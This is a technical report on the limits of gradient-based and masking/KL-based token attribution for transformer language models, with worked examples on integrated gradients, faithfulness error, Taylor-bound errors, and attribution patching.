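# Limits of gradient-only and KL-only attribution for transformer language models

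## What token attribution measures and when it is faithful

Token attribution methods explain a language model's output by giving each input token a score that represents how much it contributed to that output. A token is a word or a piece of a word. If a model continues "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", a method might give "Colosseum" a high score and "The" a score near zero. People use these scores to debug wrong answers, look for biases, and check whether an answer is based on a document in the prompt.

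Many attribution methods score tokens in one of two ways. Some take derivatives of the output with respect to the input, and others hide a token and measure how much the model's predictions change. Both reduce a very nonlinear function to one number per token, so each loses different information.

### From a prompt to a log-probability

The models in this report are decoder-only transformers, the architecture behind GPT-style systems. They take a sequence of tokens and give each token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a running sum. The model first looks up each input token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, in a table. The embeddings of n tokens, stacked as rows, form a matrix X. Each position then has its own vector, called the residual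 stream, which passes through the layers. Every layer adds two updates to it, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network.

Attention moves information between positions. At position i, an attention head computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i, and adds up what it finds there:

head output at i = Σ over j ≤ i of aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_V · W_O

The matrices W_V and W_O are learned during training. The weights aᵢⱼ depend on the input. To compute them, the head compares the vector at i with the vector at each j and normalises the results so that they sum to one. Because j never exceeds i, no position receives anything from a later token. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, applying a nonlinear function between two matrix multiplications.

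At the last position, the model rescales the final residual vector h_L (layer normalisation, LN) and multiplies it by a final matrix W_U to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the resulting next-token distribution as softmax(W_U · LN(h_L)).

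Attribution needs a single number to explain. Pick the output token whose prediction is in question, the target token y, and write g(X) for the log-probability that the model gives it:

g(X) = ℓ_y − log Σ over v of exp(ℓ_v)

Here ℓ_v is the logit of vocabulary token v, and the logarithm is natural. g is 0 when the model gives the target probability 1, and negative otherwise. Because of the second term, g can fall when a competitor's logit rises, even if the target's own logit doesn't change. Although the residual stream is a sum, the attention weights, feed-forward nonlinearity, normalisation and softmax prevent g from being a sum over input tokens.

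### Masking and the log-probability drop

The direct way to test whether a prediction depends on a token is to remove the token and run the model again. Masking means replacing or deleting a token so that the model no longer receives its information. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) lists a zero vector, an average embedding, and a special placeholder vector as possible replacements. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which scores whole sentences of a prompt, deletes the text outright. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with masked inputs from the start, so its training already included missing tokens.

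Write R for the set of masked tokens and X∖R for the embeddings after masking. The embedding change is ΔX = X − X∖R, which has zeros in every row outside R. (It exists only for schemes that replace tokens. Deletion shortens the matrix, and the subtraction no longer makes sense.) The log-probability drop is then

g(X) − g(X∖R)

A drop of 0.69 means that masking R halved the target's probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a change of that size, in either direction, as their threshold for calling a sentence relevant to a response. A negative drop means that masking the token made the target more likely.

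A prompt of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible sets R. Running the model on all of them is infeasible unless the prompt is short, so people use scores instead.

### Two families of scores

Gradient-only scores use just the first derivatives of the output. Differentiating g with respect to token i's embedding gives d numbers, one per coordinate, which a method must reduce to a single score. It can take the length of the gradient vector, which measures sensitivity, or the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, known as gradient × input. The dot product estimates how much g would fall if token i's embedding were set to zero, assuming g keeps the slope it has at the real input. A single backward pass produces the derivatives for every token. Integrated gradients (IG) is also a gradient-only method. It averages the gradient over many points on a path from a baseline input, such as all zeros, to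 the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs.

Divergence-only scores come from masking. One masks token i, runs the model again, and measures the distance between the original next-token distribution P and the new one Q. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ over v of P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

The KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after masking token i is their average log-ratio over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the first distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the target token alone, the log-ratio is the drop in log-probability from masking token i. Scoring each token requires one additional run of the model. Divergence scores belong to a wider group of perturbation methods, the simplest of which record only the change in the target's probability.

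### A prompt that gives the answer twice

Suppose a prompt contains a question and two sentences that each state the answer. Let a be 1 when the first sentence is present and 0 when it is masked, and let b do the same for the second. Let the model's probability for the correct answer token be σ(−3 + 6a + 6b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Each sentence is treated as one unit and receives one score.

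| Sentences present | Probability of target | Log-probability g | Drop from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9999 | −0.0001 | 0 |
| Either one | 0.953 | −0.049 | 0.048 |
| Neither | 0.047 | −3.049 | 3.048 |

Masking either sentence alone lowers g by 0.048, which makes the answer about 5% less likely. Masking both lowers g by 3.048, which cuts the probability by a factor of 21. This is an interaction, meaning that the combined effect of two parts differs from the sum of their separate effects. The effect of adding a sentence also depends on whether the other is already present. When both are masked, adding one raises g by 3, and then adding the other raises it by a further 0.048.

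The situation this toy formula describes is common. Any prompt made of several retrieved documents is likely to contain the same fact more than once.

### Faithfulness as an error

Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the output depends on, measured by intervention. Pramanik and colleagues, whose HETA method combines several kinds of score, turn this into a number. They add up the scores of the tokens in R and compare the total with the drop that masking R causes:

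faithfulness error on R = | g(X) − g(X∖R) − Σ over i in R of scoreᵢ |

They also want the scores over the whole context to add up to roughly the drop from masking all of it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this kind of sum rule "the closest the field has to a universal target".

In the two-sentence example there are three sets to test: the first sentence, the second, and both. If each sentence's score is its own drop of 0.048, the error is zero on the single sentences but 2.95 on the pair. If each score is half the joint drop, 1.524, the error is zero on the pair but 1.476 on each single sentence. No two scores can fit all three tests, because the joint drop exceeds the sum of the single drops by 2.95. Scoring each sentence at about 1.03 makes the largest error as small as possible, and the error is then 0.98 on every test. So a large faithfulness error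 can mean that a method estimated its scores badly, or that no additive scores could have fit the drops well.

This way of scoring assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that different parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this the linearity assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They say that the literature relies on it, but that they do not necessarily endorse it.

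Even within an additive definition, the result depends heavily on which output one explains. If we use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the log-probability, the example gives 9 with both sentences, 3 with one and −3 with neither. Removing one sentence lowers the log-odds by 6 and removing both lowers it by 12, so there is no interaction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their linear model on this scale. In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica, and two sentences account for most of the response. The effect of removing both is close to the sum of the effects of removing each. Whether two sentences interact therefore depends partly on the scale. I think the interaction still matters to someone who wants to know whether the answer survives an edit to the prompt, because they care about the probability, which barely changes after one deletion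 and collapses after two.

Other definitions don't use a sum. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the inputs those interventions create. Others require only that the scores rank the effects of deletions correctly or, as in the experiments of *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), that the target's probability falls sharply without the top-scoring tokens and stays high with only those tokens.

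Two correct attribution calculations can disagree if they use different baselines. Sarpong and Commey take the function x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. The first calculation splits the credit because both inputs changed, while the second gives all the credit to the only input that changed. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that people who publish scores should also publish their assumptions. For the additive error above, the assumptions are the choice of g as the output, the masking scheme, and the collection of sets R used for testing.

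### Faithful is not the same as convincing

A reader shown the two-sentence prompt would probably highlight both sentences, but those highlights are not evidence of how the model reached its answer. A model that had memorised the answer in training might ignore both sentences, and the highlights would look just as sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people. They argue that human judgement cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation.

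Their best illustration is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and the system would help them make better decisions, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the model worked. The danger is greatest when someone acts on the explanation itself, such as a judge who takes the factors highlighted in a prediction of reoffending to be the model's actual grounds.

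Cohen-Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between sources that caused a statement and sources that support it. When a model misreads a sentence in the prompt and produces a false claim, nothing in the prompt supports the claim, but a faithful method should still identify the misread sentence because it caused the claim.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since any explanation simpler than the model will fail on some input. They wanted researchers to assess how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

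### The same question inside the model

Attribution can also measure how much the output depends on an attention head or a neuron instead of a token. The standard experiment is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an example. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation overwritten by the saved one. The experimenter measures how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change, and repeats this for every component of interest. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment identifies components that handle the landmark but not those that handle, for example, English grammar. Ferrando and colleagues note that the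 change can be measured as a difference in logits or a KL divergence.

The direction of the patch matters, as it did with the two sentences. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary, while copying from the original into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that fires if either A or B does. Corrupting only one of them changes nothing, because the other still makes C fire. If both are corrupted, restoring either one brings the behaviour back. If C needs both A and B, the pattern reverses. The two-sentence prompt is a weaker version of the either-or case. Trained models contain clearer examples, such as backup attention heads that take over when a researcher disables the main ones. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

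Activation patching needs a separate run for every component and every prompt. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient-based estimate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, write the two side by side. Let F(t) be the output measure when one shifts each component i by a fraction tᵢ of the way from its original activation to its replacement. Then

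exact effect of patching i = F(only tᵢ = 1) − F(0)

attribution-patching estimate = ∂F/∂tᵢ at t = 0

Exact patching measures a finite change, while the gradient estimate uses the slope at the starting point. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) accept the slope because the compute needed for exact patching grows in proportion to the number of components and can be prohibitive for the largest models. Zhang and colleagues work with models of up to 32 billion parameters and tens of thousands of components per layer, where one backward pass yields every estimate for a prompt.

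## How gradient scores are computed and how large their error is

Every gradient score starts from ∇ᵢg, the vector of d derivatives of g with respect to token i's embedding. Methods differ in where they evaluate that vector and how they turn it into a single score.

### The plain gradient and gradient × input

The plain gradient score is the vector's length:

scoreᵢ = ‖∇ᵢg(X)‖

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if token i's embedding can move by a distance of at most ε in any direction, the largest possible change in the output is, to first order, ε times the length of the gradient. The score is a length and has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a token helped or hurt the prediction. The direction that causes the largest change also need not point towards any real token, or towards the masked one.

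Gradient × input fixes the direction. It asks about the step from the token's embedding xᵢ to zero:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∇ᵢg(X)

If masking replaces the token with another vector xᵢ′, the score becomes (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∇ᵢg(X). Adding these scores over the masked set R gives ∇g(X) · ΔX, an estimate of the total drop in log-probability.

The estimate can be very inaccurate. In the two-sentence prompt from the previous section, g = log σ(−3 + 6a + 6b), and its derivative with respect to either sentence is 6(1 − p), where p is the target's probability. With both sentences present, p is 0.9999, so each sentence scores 0.0007, for a total of 0.0015. Masking both lowers g by 3.05, about two thousand times as much. If we take the gradient at the masked prompt instead, where p is 0.047, each sentence scores 5.7 and the total is 11.4, nearly four times too large.

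The function is almost flat at one end of the step and steep at the other. The flat end is an example of saturation, where the output barely responds to small changes although a large change would move it. (Attention weights can saturate too, inside the model.)

### The exact error of a one-point estimate

Taylor's theorem says how large this error is. Draw a straight line from the masked input to the real one and follow g along it:

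h(t) = g(X∖R + tΔX)

Then h(0) = g(X∖R) and h(1) = g(X). If h has a continuous second derivative, there is some t* between 0 and 1 for which

h(1) = h(0) + h′(0) + ½h″(t*)

By the chain rule, h′(0) is ∇g(X∖R) · ΔX, which is the gradient estimate of the drop. The second derivative h″(t*) is ΔXᵀH(ξ)ΔX, where H is the Hessian and ξ is the point on the line at t*. (Here ΔX is one long vector, with the rows laid end to end.) Moving the estimate to the left side gives

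| g(X) − g(X∖R) − ∇g(X∖R) · ΔX | = ½ | ΔXᵀH(ξ)ΔX |

This is the identity in Lemma A2.1 of the HETA paper by Pramanik and colleagues, and it is correct. The lemma uses the gradient at the masked input, but the same formula holds with the gradient at the real input and a different ξ.

In the two-sentence example, ΔXᵀHΔX equals −144p(1 − p). The estimate from the masked prompt misses by 8.38, and half of 144p(1 − p) equals 8.38 when p is about 0.13, which occurs roughly a tenth of the way from the masked prompt to the full one. We could find this point, ξ, only because we already knew the true drop, so we can use the identity to explain an error after the fact but not to predict one. The Hessian at the full prompt can't replace the one at ξ, because it would give an error of only 0.009.

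Pramanik and colleagues derive an upper bound from the identity:

error ≤ ½ ‖H(ξ)‖ · ‖ΔX‖²

‖H(ξ)‖ is the largest eigenvalue of H(ξ) in absolute value, which is the strongest curvature in any direction. With curvature held fixed, doubling the step length can quadruple the error, and masking is a long step because it removes an entire embedding. When ξ is unknown, the bound has to use the largest curvature anywhere on the line. In the example, this gives a bound of 18, about twice the actual error.

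### The lower bound does not hold

The same lemma claims a minimum error. If every eigenvalue of H(ξ) is at least μ in absolute value, with μ above zero, then supposedly

error ≥ ½ μ ‖ΔX‖²

The proof writes ΔXᵀHΔX as Σ λⱼyⱼ², where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of H and the yⱼ are the components of ΔX along the eigenvectors. It then replaces each λⱼ with μ, the smallest of the absolute values |λⱼ|. This step is valid when all the eigenvalues have the same sign. When the signs are mixed, positive and negative terms cancel, and the sum can be as small as zero in magnitude.

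The function g = ab is a counterexample to the lemma. Its Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, with eigenvalues +1 and −1, so μ = 1. For a step from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which changes only a, the lemma requires an error of at least ½. The actual error is zero, because g is 0 at both ends and the gradient at the start is zero, which makes the estimated change 0 as well. The error is still zero if the step starts from (0, b), because g is linear in a whenever b is fixed.

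This case is not unusual. Any function that is linear in each input separately, and nonlinear only through interactions, has a Hessian with eigenvalues of both signs, because the Hessian's diagonal is zero and a matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal. These interactions motivate second-order methods.

Pramanik and colleagues partly acknowledge this in a remark after the proof, where they say the error may be small in "flat or sign-cancelling directions". But a sign-cancelling direction satisfies every assumption of the lemma, and the lemma's conclusion is false for it. Assuming that all the eigenvalues have the same sign, so that g curves consistently upwards or downwards, would fix the lemma.

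The two-sentence example shows a different weakness of the lower bound. There g depends only on a + b, so it stays constant when a increases and b decreases by the same amount, and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. This violates the assumption that μ is positive, so the bound gives no information about the estimate's error of 8.38. A long prompt's Hessian has one eigenvalue for every coordinate of every embedding, and a single zero eigenvalue is enough to make the bound uninformative.

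The lemma shows that gradient estimates can have large errors, and how large, but not that they must. Integrated gradients gets the joint drop exactly right without computing a second derivative, contrary to the lemma's closing claim that the error can't fall below the curvature floor "without incorporating second-order information".

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with saturation. Its example is a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at x = 1 and staying there. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so it attributes none of the increase in f to x, even though x is the only input.

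Their remedy is to collect gradients along the whole route from a baseline X′ to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢg(X′ + α(X − X′)) dα

In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line and adds up the d coordinates of each token. In a typical recent use, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applies IG to two Phi-3 models that must label a prompt "Evaluation" or "Deployment". It explains the difference between the logits of those two words, using an all-zero baseline and m = 50 points.

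IG's main appeal is completeness, meaning that its scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. If h(t) is the output along the line, the scores sum to the integral of h′(t) from 0 to 1, which is h(1) − h(0). For the network above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so x scores 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output.

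With both sentences masked as the baseline, IG gives each sentence 1.52, half the true drop of 3.05 for the pair. These are the scores from the previous section that fit the pair exactly but miss each single sentence by 1.48. Completeness guarantees the correct total only for the set R that the baseline masks. Two forward passes are enough to compute that total, g(X) − g(X′), so IG adds only a way to divide it.

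How the total is divided between the two sentences depends on the path. If the path restores the first sentence completely before starting the second, the first scores 3.00 and the second 0.048, which also sum to 3.05. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle every case. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives all the credit to x₁, while averaging over the orders in which the inputs can be switched on gives each input ½. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

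### A zero score that is correct

Pramanik and colleagues argue that IG, like the plain gradient, can miss influence. Their example is f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the input (0, 0), with a baseline of (−1, −1). Along the path from baseline to input, the quantity inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2. It is always negative, so every gradient is zero and x₁ and x₂ both score zero. They count this as a failure because increasing x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1.

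But IG attributes the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, and here both outputs are 0. Replacing either or both inputs with their baseline values changes nothing, so every log-probability-style drop in this example is zero, and zero is the right score. The effect of setting x₁ to 2.1 is a separate question. IG gives the correct scores for it, 0.1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, when the path runs from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (2.1, 0). They acknowledge that IG gives a positive score once the path crosses the hinge.

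The example doesn't fit their lemma either. A ReLU's second derivative is undefined at its hinge and zero everywhere else, so the Hessian could not detect the rise to 0.1.

A better example against IG is f = (x₁ − x₂)², which measures whether two inputs differ. With input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ are equal all along the straight path, so every gradient is zero and IG scores both at zero, no matter how many points it uses. Yet masking either one alone changes the output from 0 to 1. Completeness still holds, since masking both leaves the output at 0.

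### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero. They used a black picture for images and the all-zero embedding for text, though they admitted that the all-zero embedding "does not correspond to a valid input". They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a complete lack of importance. Their advice about an output near zero assumes that the output is a probability. A log-probability of zero means certainty, so for g the scores explain a difference between two prompts rather than the prediction itself.

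The choice of baseline varies a lot between papers. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four for RoBERTa, a model that reads text in both directions: zeros, the embedding of the mask token, the embedding of the padding token, and the mean of all embeddings. For a related score of whole layers, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses a prompt in which every token has the ID 0. This prompt repeats the first entry in the vocabulary, so it is not the same as a zero vector.

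The RoBERTa paper also describes sequential IG, which masks one word at a time and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. It gives each sentence in the two-sentence prompt a score of 0.048, compared with 1.52 from the fully masked baseline. Both scores are computed correctly. Because only one token changes in sequential IG, completeness forces the score to equal the drop in log-probability from masking that token, which two forward passes would give with less compute.

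As a possible remedy, *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the scores computed from many baselines spread along the line between the original baseline and the input. The averaged scores no longer satisfy completeness. With evenly spread baselines, their sum falls short by the difference between the average output along the path and the output at the original baseline. For the two-sentence prompt, the average g on the path is −0.51, so the scores sum to 0.51 instead of 3.05. The sum is this small because most of the path lies in the flat region, where the output is already close to its value at the input.

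The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids part of the difficulty of choosing a baseline for integrated gradients (IG) because it was trained with masked tokens throughout. It learned a mask embedding that represents "no information at this position", which the researchers use as the IG baseline. An ordinary autoregressive model has no such embedding and was never trained to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

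### Paths through embeddings that no token has

Integrated gradients (IG) averages gradients along a line from a baseline to a real embedding, and the points between them usually don't match any token's embedding. Liu and colleagues examined the gradients at these points, using a prompt that leads LLaMA-3.2 1B towards the word "liberal". The plain gradient of the target's logit attributes the prediction mainly to "Columbia". IG from a zero baseline instead gives heavy weight to the earliest tokens.

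They then examined the gradient at individual points on the path. Near the baseline, at about 1% of the real embeddings, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few positions. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to put much of their weight on the first tokens regardless of what those tokens are. Further along, function words such as "and" often ranked highest. The pattern resembled the plain gradient only close to the real input.

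This diagnosis uses the length of each token's IG vector as its score, instead of the usual sum of the vector's coordinates. The length doesn't reflect cancellation between positive and negative coordinates, and the lengths don't add up to the change in output. Some of the weight on early tokens might disappear if the coordinates were summed.

Their broader benchmark covers six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. For each method, they zeroed the embeddings of the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. Across the twelve combinations of model and task, IG with 20 points was clearly better than gradient × input once (on translation with Gemma-3 4B), within 0.01 of it five times, and clearly worse six times. On the last-word task with Gemma-3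 1B, the measure was −0.69 for IG and −1.56 for gradient × input, where a more negative number is better. IG needed about twenty times the computation. Zeroing embeddings also gives the models unnatural inputs, which limits the test, but the results provide no reason to expect that IG's theoretical advantages carry over to language models.

### The number of steps

The proof of completeness is about an integral, and a computer evaluates a sum. The formula in the original paper averages the gradient at m evenly spaced points, the last of which is the real input. With m = 1 this is just the gradient at the input times the difference from the baseline, so gradient × input is one-step IG from zero. For the two-sentence prompt the sum approaches the true drop of 3.05 slowly:

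| Steps m | Sum of the two scores | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 1.93 | 37% |
| 20 | 2.76 | 9% |
| 50 | 2.93 | 4% |
| 300 | 3.03 | 0.6% |

Nearly all of the change in g happens in the first third of the path, and a coarse grid misses it. Pramanik and colleagues say that IG can underrepresent influence near sharp transitions. This describes the finite sum well, but it can't be true of the total under the exact integral. Placing the points better helps more than adding points. Five gradients, each taken at the middle of its interval instead of the end, give 3.04.

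*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) bounds the error of the end-of-interval rule by L‖Δ‖²/(2m), where m is the number of steps, Δ is the change from baseline to input, and L is the maximum rate at which the gradient changes along the path. This bound is the curvature term of Lemma A2.1 divided by m. In the example, the bound at five steps is 3.6 and the actual error is 1.12.

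One rarely knows L, but Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in outputs and adding steps if the two disagree. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the gap within 5%, and that a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap is exactly the numerical error in the summed scores. The comparison checks only the sum, so if one token's score is too high and another's is too low by the same amount, the gap is zero even though both scores are wrong.

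The number of steps researchers use with current models varies widely. In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) use five for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A rough ranking may be enough for their purpose, because they need only the three most positive and three most negative tokens to steer the model's behaviour. Removing those tokens moved the model's preferences in the expected direction. *XU-RS* (2026) uses 512 points for each of 123 baselines and 2,048 for each of five others, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

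Too few steps can also change a finding. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses an integrated form of attribution patching and measures a difference in how similar two sets of attributions are. With one step, the difference was 0.06, and its confidence interval included zero. The difference was clearly above zero with four steps (0.31) and with the seven steps used in the main analysis (0.26).

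### What complete scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive score does not guarantee that increasing the feature would increase the output, even with a good baseline, a harmless path and an exact integral. Assuming that it does is one way people tend to read too much into the scores.

Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. IG qualifies, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added.

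With a single feature, completeness forces the score to be f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. Two models can have the same values at x and x′ even if one is rising at x and the other is falling. They get identical scores, so the score can't be used to tell which way the output would move. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of features, showing that for any model behaviour near x and any score, some model in the class has both.

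They put the consequence in terms of a test that reads the scores and decides between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity and specificity are its success rates on models of each kind, taking the worst case. For any such test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves equality. The result has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood in question.
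- The class of models is rich enough to include functions with either behaviour inside the neighbourhood and two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and for them most attribution methods are right.

These conditions limit what the theorem implies for language models. It concerns small changes to a feature near its current value, such as nudging an embedding. Masking a token moves it all the way to the baseline, outside that neighbourhood, and with a single feature IG gives the effect of masking exactly. The result is also a worst case over all the models in a class. It shows that the score alone can't rule out that IG misleads on a particular trained model, not that IG does mislead there. IG satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what one may infer from its scores. Sarpong and Commey's summary,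 that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is looser than this.

Attribution scores can also do badly in average cases. For the simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that under mild conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign at x = 1 between a quarter and a half of the time. In experiments that did not include language models, they also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tried to infer from the scores whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. IG and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

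The plain gradient is provably reliable at detecting whether the output responds to a feature when changes are small enough, because it is defined by such changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. This works, but they need roughly 20,000 evaluations to find out whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, even when the output can change no faster than the input.

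## Where gradients mislead inside a transformer

A gradient estimate fails where the function curves. Inside a transformer, the curvature comes from the softmax in attention, the normalisation before each layer, the nonlinear functions in the feed-forward networks, and products of two quantities that both depend on the input. A backward pass multiplies the slopes of the operations between the output and a token, so one misleading slope distorts every score that depends on it. Most of the evidence comes from attribution patching, because researchers can check each estimate for an internal component against an exact patch. Token gradients are computed through the same operations and have the same errors.

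### Saturated attention

An attention head computes its weights from a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it reads from. The scaled dot product of the query with key j is the attention score sⱼ, and softmax turns the scores into the weights aⱼ. If key j changes and the other keys stay fixed, the softmax reduces to the logistic function:

aⱼ = σ(sⱼ − c), with c = log Σ over k ≠ j of exp(sₖ)

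The attention weight aⱼ is a sigmoid of sⱼ − c, where sⱼ is the score for position j and c is the log-sum-exp of the other scores. Its slope with respect to sⱼ is aⱼ(1 − aⱼ), which is close to zero when the head gives position j nearly all of its attention or nearly none. If a replacement key moves sⱼ from 6 above c to 6 below it, aⱼ falls by 0.995, from 0.998 to 0.002. The slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.03 over those twelve units. The gradient can also overestimate the change. At sⱼ = c the slope is ¼, so it predicts that a drop of twelve units will lower the weight by 3, although the weight starts at 0.5 and cannot go below zero.

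Kramár and colleagues looked for this error in the open model Pythia-12B. Their original prompt gave the city Barcelona and asked for the country, and a second prompt about Beijing supplied the replacement activations. They ranked the queries, keys, values and outputs of every attention head by exact patching and by attribution patching, then compared the rankings. Attribution patching ranked many components with large effects very low, especially keys and queries. Replacing many of these keys and queries substantially changed an attention weight, as one would expect if saturation had flattened the gradient.

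Their repair computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows it. For a patched query or key, it works out the new attention weights and then takes

estimate = Σ over k of (new aₖ − old aₖ) · ∂F/∂aₖ

where F is the output measure. In the example above, the repair would use the true change of 0.995 in place of 0.03. Patching a key affects the weights at every later position, so the obvious calculation grows with the cube of the prompt length. But when one score changes, the remaining weights keep their proportions to each other, and a single number per query and key describes the whole change. With this shortcut, repairing all the keys and queries costs less than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt it removed most of the misses that the full method, AtP*, removed.

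Attention saturation affects only part of a token's gradient score. A token's embedding influences a head through its value, which the head copies, and through its key, which helps determine how much the head copies. Saturation suppresses the gradient through the key but leaves the gradient through the value intact. So a token that receives nearly all of a head's attention can still have a large gradient, but that gradient omits most of the token's role in attracting the attention.

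### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

The residual stream carries a component's output to the end of the model, where it affects the prediction directly. The output also changes what later layers compute, and this indirect effect often has the opposite sign to the direct one.

Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient estimates the direct effect exactly but overstates the indirect one by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. An 11% error would reduce it to 0.01. The component drops far down the ranking even though the estimate of each effect was fairly accurate.

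To check for cancellation, Kramár and colleagues divided each component's direct effect by its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among components that have a direct effect. For the three worst misses among Pythia-12B's feed-forward neurons, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of 8 or 9% in the indirect effect is enough to bring the estimate to zero. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so its miss needs another explanation, such as two indirect routes that cancel. Three neurons on one prompt are enough to show that cancellation happens, but not to estimate how often.

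Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a parallel result for pieces of a single internal state. To first order, the effects of patching orthogonal pieces add up to the effect of patching the whole state, so one piece can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other pieces shift the output in the opposite direction. By the same arithmetic, a direct effect twelve times the total effect indicates that later layers strongly counteract it, not that the component matters twelve times as much as it seems to.

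The repair for cancellation, GradDrop, interrupts one layer at a time:

1. Run the model once on the original prompt and keep its activations.
2. Choose a layer and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream set to zero. This removes every route that passes through the layer.
3. Compute the attribution-patching estimate for every component from the altered gradient.
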